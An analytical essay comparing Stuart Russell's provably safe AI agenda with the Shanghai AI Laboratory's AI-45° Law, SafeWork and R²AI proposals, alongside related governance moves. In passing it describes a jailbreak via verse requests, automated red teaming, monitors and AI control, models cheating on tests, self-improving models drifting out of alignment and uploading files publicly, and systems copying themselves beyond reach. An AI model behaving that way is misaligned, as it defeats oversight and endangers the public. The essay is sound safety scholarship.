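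One of the paper's simpler examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The specification could be a list of forbidden sequences, the world model would describe how the machine turns instructions into DNA, and the verifier would have to show that no instruction produces anything on the list. For a driverless car, which is more complex, the specification is a ranked set of traffic and safety rules, and the world model covers other drivers, pedestrians and the weather. Monitors check during the journey that the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of core rules.

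The paper ranks verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read. A standard set of tests reaches level 2, and automated attacks that adapt to the system's responses reach level 4. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where the developer knows how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unchecked.

The AI at the centre of this scheme need not be transparent. An opaque LLM could propose actions, so long as the verifier showed that each was acceptable before it took effect. The system as a whole would then be safe because of how it was built, even though nobody understood the network inside it. This is much less radical than Russell's joke about the giant birds, in which the breeders have picked the wrong technology.

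Russell's own research aims for a system that people can fully understand. He told AI2050's *Community Perspective*, an interview for a research fellowship programme, that he wants to understand rigorously how a system works, "what it knows, what it wants, and what it will do". His main tool is probabilistic programming, in which a programmer describes how causes produce observations, including the chance events, and a general algorithm infers the likely causes from the observations. For example, a program might specify that a kitchen catches fire on one day in 1,000, that the smoke alarm sounds in 95% of fires, and that it also sounds on 1% of days without a fire. When the alarm sounds, the program calculates about a 9% chance of fire. Anyone who doubts the answer can find the number they disagree with and change it, which nobody can do with the parameters of an LLM.

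The difficulty is writing such programs for everything an LLM seems to know. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes a possible shortcut in which researchers extract what a neural network has learned and rewrite it as verified code. It illustrates the limit of this approach with the example of a physicist, who can usually write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one that lets her recognise her mother.

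### Can anyone specify harm?

To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, a developer would need an enormously detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens next. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it *believes* to be harmful, but would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of an opaque system. A measurable stand-in, such as the number of complaints, tends to stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it, an effect known as Goodhart's law.

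Dalrymple and colleagues raise these problems, and their best reply is that engineers often don't need a definition of harm. Engineers already write specifications for robots that avoid collisions and for the software in medical devices. A whole system can also be easier to specify than its parts. For example, a carmaker can state formally that the car must not hit anyone, even if it can't define what counts as correctly recognising a pedestrian.

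They also reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of the goal, so the difficulty is not special to theirs. This is less convincing. If a company trains a chatbot on a poor measure of helpfulness, users notice that the chatbot is worse. But if a company proves its system safe against a poor specification, the proof can certify an unsafe system as safe.

Russell's red lines avoid the problem of formally defining harm, because each one forbids something narrower. But his one-in-100-million limit on risk applies to extinction and loss of control, and nobody has written a formal definition of losing control. What developers could plausibly prove would still not rule out the outcomes Russell fears most.

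### Proofs about a model, and the real world

Even a correct proof covers only what was modelled. Attackers have broken into systems with formally verified software by exploiting physical properties of the hardware, which the proofs did not cover.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a world model should include its own uncertainty, and they give a formula for a simple case. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably behaves safely for *n* steps in the model will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The formula shows how accurate the model must be. With an error probability of one in a million per step, the chance of failure over a thousand steps could be as high as about 1 in 1,000. Reducing that to 1 in 100 million would require an error probability of about 1 in 100 billion per step.

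People are the hardest part of the world to model. The paper suggests listing everything a person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. This avoids predicting what anyone will do, but if the list is long enough to be realistic, there may be few useful actions that can be proven safe in all of those cases.

The paper also argues that an AI system capable of carrying out a complicated plan against humanity must be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. That may be true, but people might still be unable to read and check such a model, and the paper concedes that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability for human behaviour. A stronger reply is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world. A company that relies on testing assumes that deployment will resemble the tests, usually without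 writing that assumption down.

### Nobody has built one

No guaranteed-safe system can do what an LLM does. Russell acknowledges this, and told Whitworth that the route to safe AI is a "long, narrow, difficult technology path" that the industry is not following.

Russell's side can fairly say that the industry has hardly tried safety by design. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Two were about safety by design, while 31 were about improving human feedback. Delaney and colleagues did not expect the companies' incentives to change this. The count leaves out unpublished work, and it is equally consistent with companies neglecting a promising approach and with their researchers considering it and thinking it wouldn't work.

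*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that an agent should learn both a predictive model of its environment and a symbolic version of that model that a verifier can analyse. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers learned world models whose error can be measured. Those results cover only parts of the proposed system, and the paper presents the complete system as a vision.

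A provably safe replacement for LLMs would now have to match more capable systems than when Russell coined the slogan. In the same interview, in December 2025, he suggested that LLMs "may have reached pretty much the plateau" and hoped that a burst bubble would give researchers a decade to redirect the technology, but progress sped up instead.

### Cheaper proofs

The same progress may have removed one obstacle. In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues admitted that proving even simple properties of software took much specialist labour, and hoped that AI would do most of it. By late 2026, AI was doing much harder work. In October, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, and the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with proof code that a computer can check. In December, another OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional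 Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology, with the main result proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026).

Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a checker can be a few hundred lines of code, so a regulator could trust a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. Having AI write proofs should save the most work where a clear specification already exists. One of the paper's examples is translating a program from C into Rust, where the main requirement is that the new program do the same thing as the old one.

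No one has turned "this system never defames a real person" into a precise statement, as mathematicians had done for the Poincaré conjecture long before anyone proved it. A checker will accept a valid proof even if it proves the wrong statement. AI can help by suggesting specifications and finding cases where two of them disagree, but people still have to decide which one they meant. A better prover also can't prove something false, so if a model cheats in 0.8% of runs, no prover will ever show that it doesn't cheat.

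### What governments and companies have adopted

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Russell's centre at Berkeley helped organise, urged governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed it by its launch at the United Nations in September 2025, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). Russell said there that highly capable AI could be the most significant event in human history, and that world powers must "act decisively to ensure it is not the last". The call covers both uses and behaviours of AI, but its short text does not specify any red line or who must prove what. In late November 2026, weeks before the deadline, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking for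 a global framework within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

American states have moved part of the burden onto developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains that California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and that New York will do so from January 2027. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these states requires a company to prove, before release, that its system won't cross a red line. Khanna (2026), a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives, has proposed a scheme much closer to Russell's, with a federal agency, certification before release, and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models.

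The EU has stronger powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). But the Commission has to find a reason to act against a model. Providers don't have to get approval first, as aircraft makers do before their planes can fly.

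The proposal that sounds most like Russell came from OpenAI. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and that a company show its safeguards are adequate before passing a limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). This changes the order Altman had planned in 2023, which was to make AGI and then figure out how to make it safe.

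The limits, though, would be on capability. OpenAI suggests measuring this by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is easy to calculate, as a red line should be, but no ordinary person would think it obviously unacceptable for a machine to predict text too well. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Even with a perfect measure, someone would have to decide which safeguards are adequate, and Russell wants developers to answer that question with a proof.

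## How Zhou Bowen and the Shanghai AI Laboratory use the distinction

Like Russell, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen contrasts "make AI safe" with "make safe AI" and prefers the second. But Russell wants developers to prove in advance what a system will never do, while Zhou wants a system that keeps learning to be safe as it becomes more capable.

Zhou worked for IBM in the United States for more than ten years and then ran AI work at the Chinese online retailer JD.com, according to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* The laboratory is state-backed and trains its own models. Logogram counts it among the most active organisations in Chinese AI safety research, particularly because it tests models for dangerous capabilities.

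In Chinese, "make AI safe" is 使AI安全 and "make safe AI" is 构建安全的AI. The English phrases differ only in word order, but the Chinese ones use different verbs, 使 (to cause to be) and 构建 (to construct), which makes the contrast harder to miss.

The word 安全 is more ambiguous, because it means both safety and security. For years, senior Communist Party leaders used a phrase that Carnegie Endowment (2024) translates as "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable". The context suggested they mostly meant national security and sovereign control over AI. A Chinese official who calls for 安全 AI may therefore mean something quite different from Russell.

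### The AI-45° Law

Zhou introduced the AI-45° Law at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. Under the law, AI should advance along a 45-degree line on a graph with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical. Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025) explains that the law allows short-term fluctuations but that AI should not stay below or above the line for long. At a forum that Concordia AI held during the conference, Zhou's colleague Wang Yingchun described the aim as a ratio of roughly 1:1.

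Safety has no natural unit, so the ratio of a model's safety to its capability depends on how each is measured. The laboratory plots models' scores on safety tests against their scores on capability tests. A model that scores 0.9 for capability and 0.7 for safety falls below the line where the two scores are equal. If the testers dropped their hardest safety questions, the same model might score 0.9 on both and fall on the line.

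The law is also a relative standard, linking improvements in safety to improvements in capability without specifying how much safety is enough. Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million, by contrast, stays the same however capable the system is. In this respect Zhou is closer to Amodei than to Russell, since Amodei wants to slow capability down so that safety can keep up. The laboratory also treats too much safety as a problem, because time spent above the line may hold back innovation unnecessarily.

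*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which Zhou co-wrote, added a "Causal Ladder" of safety techniques. Its lowest layer is approximate alignment, such as fine-tuning a model on examples of good behaviour. The middle layer lets people intervene in the system, and the top layer has the system reflect on its own actions and values. Logogram found some of the placements odd. RLHF is in the middle layer, for example, but "machine unlearning", which often uses similar training to make a model forget something, is at the bottom.

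### SafeWork

At the same conference a year later, Zhou proposed five levels of AGI, each with a matching standard of safety. An AI system at the fourth level, "Architect", would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields, and its safety mechanisms would have to adapt as the system adapted. Zhou also announced a set of projects called SafeWork, which Concordia AI's *Special Edition* describes.

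SafeWork-F1, a framework for managing severe risks co-written with Concordia AI, sets red lines and earlier warning signs for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. Self-replication is also on Russell's list of red lines, but the laboratory tests finished models for violations and does not ask for a proof. The accompanying report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025), covers 18 models and sorts risks in seven areas into green, yellow and red zones.

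SafeWork-V1 is closer to Russell's approach because it applies formal verification to code that AI agents write. This is a sensible place to start, since programs often have clear specifications. SafeWork-T1 is a platform for training safe reasoning models faster.

SafeWork-R1, a model that reasons about both text and images, seems to be Zhou's main example of making safe AI. Its developers fine-tuned a model on written-out chains of reasoning, then used reinforcement learning with automatically verifiable rewards, including rewards for safe behaviour. They report that this gives the model "intrinsic safety reasoning and self-reflection abilities".

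SafeWork-R1's safety comes from training an already capable model, which is what Russell means by retrofitting. Logogram makes a similar criticism, noting that SafeWork-R1 does not obviously differ in any fundamental way from the usual training of leading LLMs. A model that reasons about safety before it answers may well behave better than one that has only learned to refuse. But its developers still can't say what it will never do, because they don't understand its reasoning any better than the rest of the network.

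### Did Zhou take the phrase from Russell?

Russell was using the slogan by December 2023. Zhou's laboratory used it in a paper by September 2025, and the two men had several opportunities to exchange ideas in between.

Russell's meeting at Ditchley Park in October 2023 was the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. He founded the series with Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, according to Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (清华大学智能产业研究院), in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). In July 2024, Zhou gave the closing remarks at Concordia AI's forum. The executive director of Russell's Berkeley centre also spoke there, and Bengio and Dawn Song of Berkeley both called for AI that is safe by design. Zhou spoke at the Dialogues' Venice meeting that September, and in July 2025 he and Russell sat on the same panel at the World AI Conference.

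It is unclear whether Zhou and the laboratory took the phrase from Russell. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a September 2025 paper that Zhou co-wrote, puts both phrases in quotation marks but credits neither to anyone. Its references list Russell only as a co-author of other people's papers. One of these is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple and colleagues, which the laboratory cites as a leading example of "make safe AI". The laboratory therefore openly draws on an idea that Russell helped develop. Xinhua Silk Road lists "Building Inherently Safe AI" among the Chinese ideas that are shaping global AI governance.

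### An immune system for AI

R²AI stands for "resistant and resilient AI". Resistance means withstanding known threats, and resilience means recovering from unforeseen ones and adapting to them.

Sun and colleagues criticise both of Russell's options. They take "make AI safe" to mean fine-tuning such as RLHF, red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and guardrails. They say these methods work against known risks but are reactive, brittle and expensive. Their examples of "make safe AI" include formal guarantees and "Tool AI", which avoids giving a system goals of its own. They argue that these fixed designs struggle in an open environment, where attackers invent new methods and people use systems for purposes nobody anticipated.

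The objection is fair, since an LLM's users are hard to model. The paper therefore redefines "make safe AI" as "safe-by-coevolution", in which a system continually learns safety as its capability grows. The analogy is to the immune system, which develops through exposure to disease. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy is limited, because a species survives the deaths of many individuals, but one catastrophic failure of an advanced AI system could be irreversible.

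They divide "make safe AI" into five levels:

| Level | How the system stays safe |
|---|---|
| 1. Alignment | Training, including fine-tuning and RLHF, makes unsafe behaviour less likely |
| 2. Intervention | Monitors detect unsafe behaviour, and people or software stop it |
| 3. Mimetic reflection | The system imitates proven safe behaviour and thinks through consequences before acting |
| 4. Evolutionary reflection | The safety mechanisms adapt as capabilities and surroundings change |
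| 5. Verifiable reflection | The system proves that its safety guarantees hold, even under uncertainty |

Russell would recognise level 5 as safe by design, but level 1 is retrofitting. The paper's introduction puts fine-tuning methods such as RLHF under "make AI safe", but a few pages later the paper counts them as the first level of "make safe AI".

### Fast models, slow models and a wind tunnel

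The proposed system contains two models, which the paper compares to instinct and deliberation. A small "fast safe model" screens each request and passes it, with notes about possible dangers, to a large "slow safe model", which reasons about the request and writes the answer. The fast model then checks the answer before the user sees it.

The two models also learn at different speeds. Suppose someone discovers that a chatbot will give out a poison recipe if the request is in verse. Engineers can quickly retrain the fast model to catch such poems. The slow model is trained on many such incidents through reinforcement learning, and should eventually detect the same request in forms nobody has reported. The paper describes their relationship as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The slow model leads, choosing a long-term policy on the assumption that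 the fast model will make its best response. The fast model treats that policy as fixed and deals with immediate threats.

Both models train in a "safety wind tunnel", where an AI attacker tries to make them misbehave and a verifier judges whether it has succeeded. The attacker can target either model and becomes more sophisticated as the models improve. Developers add attacks from real use to keep the simulation close to what people actually try.

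The models can't learn from failures that the verifier misses. Lü (2026), in *从“说错话”到“做错事”*, reports a related warning that Cao Yixin of Fudan University gave at a forum in September 2026. Cao compared a model's capabilities to a continuous surface that evaluators can test at only a few points, and expected self-improving systems to overfit to those points. A model trained on its test results might learn which situations the tests cover, a problem that aircraft designers don't have because a wing doesn't learn from wind tunnel tests.

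Other retrofits besides fine-tuning also reappear under new names. The fast model consists of filters and detectors, which are guardrails, and the wind tunnel is automated red teaming. The paper distinguishes the tunnel from ordinary red teaming, which looks for failures at fixed times, because the tunnel would run continuously and feed its findings back into training. That could make a system much safer, since attackers would have less time to exploit each weakness, but the system would still be opaque and its developers still wouldn't know which behaviors they could rule out.

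### Does safety carry over from one update to the next?

The paper does offer an argument for lasting safety, in three steps. Let M be the "safety margin", meaning the set of conditions under which a system counts as safe:

1. At some starting time, developers build a system that is verifiably inside M.
2. Whenever a system is inside M, there is some process of coevolution that produces a next version that is also inside M.
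3. By repeating step 2, every later version stays inside M.

The third step follows from the first two by mathematical induction. The paper calls those two steps hypotheses. Nearly all the difficulty lies in the second, because developers would have to find a process that preserves safety at every update, including updates that make the system smarter than the people checking it.

Even a small chance of error adds up over repeated updates. If each update has an independent 1% chance of taking the system outside M, the chance that it stays inside for 100 updates is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the risk per update must fall to about 1 in 10,000. If leaving M meant losing control of the system, a company that made 100 updates a year would have to keep the risk per update below about 1 in 10 billion to stay under Russell's ceiling.

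The laboratory itself has provided some evidence that updates do not preserve safety by default. At the September forum, according to Lü, the laboratory's Shao Jing warned that models that improve themselves without strong safety constraints can lose their original alignment within a few rounds. A model that once uploaded files only to a private drive might start uploading them to a public one. Sun and colleagues could answer that coevolution is meant to supply those constraints, but they have yet to show that it can, because R²AI is a position paper that describes a system nobody has built.

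The paper also says that systems will sometimes leave the safety margin, and proposes "reset and recover" for when they do. Developers halt the system, use trusted earlier versions to find out what went wrong, redefine the margin if necessary, and restart from a newly verified version. The idea comes from the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each layer of defence has holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. The earlier versions serve as extra layers.

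Monitoring and recovery help a lot if they work. Suppose monitors catch nine out of ten departures before they do harm, and recovery always succeeds. The chance of getting through 100 updates without a missed departure is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, compared with 37% without them. But some failures can't be reversed this way. If a system has already copied itself to other people's computers, restoring last month's version in the laboratory doesn't remove the copies.

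The induction also needs the kind of guarantee that the paper criticises. For step 1, Sun and colleagues rely on formal verification, human oversight and existing alignment methods, citing Dalrymple and colleagues. Every reset needs a verified version too. If nobody can verify a system for an open environment, the induction cannot begin.

The laboratory could best reply that a guarantee for one version of a system, under today's conditions, is easier to obtain than a permanent one. Developers could treat each guarantee as temporary and renew it when the system or its surroundings changed. Russell could accept this, since the monitors that Dalrymple and colleagues propose for driverless cars serve a similar purpose. He would not accept good test results alone as a temporary guarantee.

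Sun and colleagues disagree with Russell more sharply about goals. They grant that AI is most dangerous when it combines intelligence, the power to act and goals of its own, and that such goals can drift. They would still build these goals in, under continual supervision, because they expect the goals to keep behaviour consistent in unfamiliar situations. In Russell's assistance game, the machine lets the human switch it off because it is unsure what the human wants. A machine with goals of its own would need some other reason to allow this.

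The laboratory presented a version of the paper at ICML, a major machine learning conference, in 2026. Its slides, *Position* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), call on researchers, companies and policymakers to advance "the Make Safe AI agenda". The slides describe this agenda as needing few resources to defend and "resilient across all risk levels". The original paper is more qualified, stating that AI systems will inevitably meet risks beyond their safeguards.

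### Zhou's case in 2026

In June 2026, Zhou made the argument in *China Cyberspace* (中国网信), the official magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China. According to Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026), he complained that companies build models first and add guardrails later, and said that China must stop treating safety as an afterthought. This is very close to what Russell wrote in 2023. The administration is China's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so an article in its magazine reaches the people who write the rules, though it does not commit them to anything.

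At the World AI Conference that July, Zhou told reporters from The Paper, a Shanghai news outlet, that people used to think of development and safety as a tug-of-war, but he now preferred to think of climbing a mountain. Climbers must secure their footing at every step, he said, and should neither ignore danger to reach the summit nor stand still for the sake of safety (Fan and Jiang, *上海人工智能实验室主任周伯文*, 2026). He also compared AI to a tiger cub that is adorable when small and may turn on people when it grows up.

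Russell would agree with Zhou about the footing and the tiger, but they differ on what to do when there is no safe next step. Russell's answer is to wait until you find one, however long that takes, but Zhou has ruled out waiting.

Zhang Jie, a colleague of Zhou's at the laboratory, puts less emphasis on building safety in. At the September forum, according to Lü, Zhang recommended "AI control", which treats the model as a black box and manages its behaviour from outside. Zhang argued that aviation became the safest form of transport without anyone completely understanding why aircraft fly. Russell uses aviation to argue the opposite, and his argument is stronger because investigators can usually explain a crash. But control may be more practical for the opaque models that companies are already releasing.

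### Endogenous safety and Chinese policy

Chinese researchers often call built-in safety "endogenous safety" (内生安全), meaning safety that comes from within a system. The term covers several quite different ideas.

Wu Jiangxing, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, uses the distinction in a sense close to Russell's. At a cybersecurity meeting in Chengdu in January 2026, Wu proposed that an AI system's safety should come from how it is built, not from repeated patching afterwards (Ma, 2026, *生成式AI加速演进,新挑战怎么防*). Wu argued that better data and training can never fully remove uncertainty about an AI system's safe limits, and that contests between attackers and defenders, a standard method in cybersecurity, don't help much because most AI failures have no attacker. Wu also wants trusted safety standards modelled on those of the car industry.

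For the Shanghai AI Laboratory, endogenous safety involves causal reasoning and formal verification, according to Xinhua Silk Road. Zeng Yi of Renmin University uses the term for something closer to a conscience. *人工智能安全风险凸显* (Zhao, Liu and Kong, 2026) reports his view that models need self-perception and empathy to form their own moral judgements, alongside external rules. This would not give Russell the proof of safety he wants, because a developer can't prove much about how an opaque system makes moral judgements.

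The Shanghai Consensus supports Russell's own programme more explicitly. Chinese and Western scientists issued it in July 2025 at the fourth meeting of the dialogues Russell co-founded. It calls for safety assurance from developers, verifiable red lines for AI behaviour, and investment in research on safe-by-design AI. Scientists from Zhou's laboratory signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio and Yao.

Official support has mostly gone to the AI-45° Law. At the 2025 conference, Huo Fupeng, an official at China's state planning agency, praised it as a leading example of Chinese thinking on advanced AI safety. The government-backed China AI Safety and Development Association released more conventional commitments there. According to Concordia AI, 22 companies have now promised measures such as safety teams, testing and greater transparency. A company could keep all of these promises and still build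 its model first and make it safe afterwards.

Bodies under the Cyberspace Administration write the AI Safety Governance Framework, which reflects the government's technical thinking. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* newsletter covered version 3.0 in September 2026. A year earlier, the Carnegie Endowment explained that the framework is not binding but may preview technical standards and possibly regulation. If it is still not binding, even a version that fully endorsed endogenous safety would not require a Chinese company to prove anything before releasing a model.
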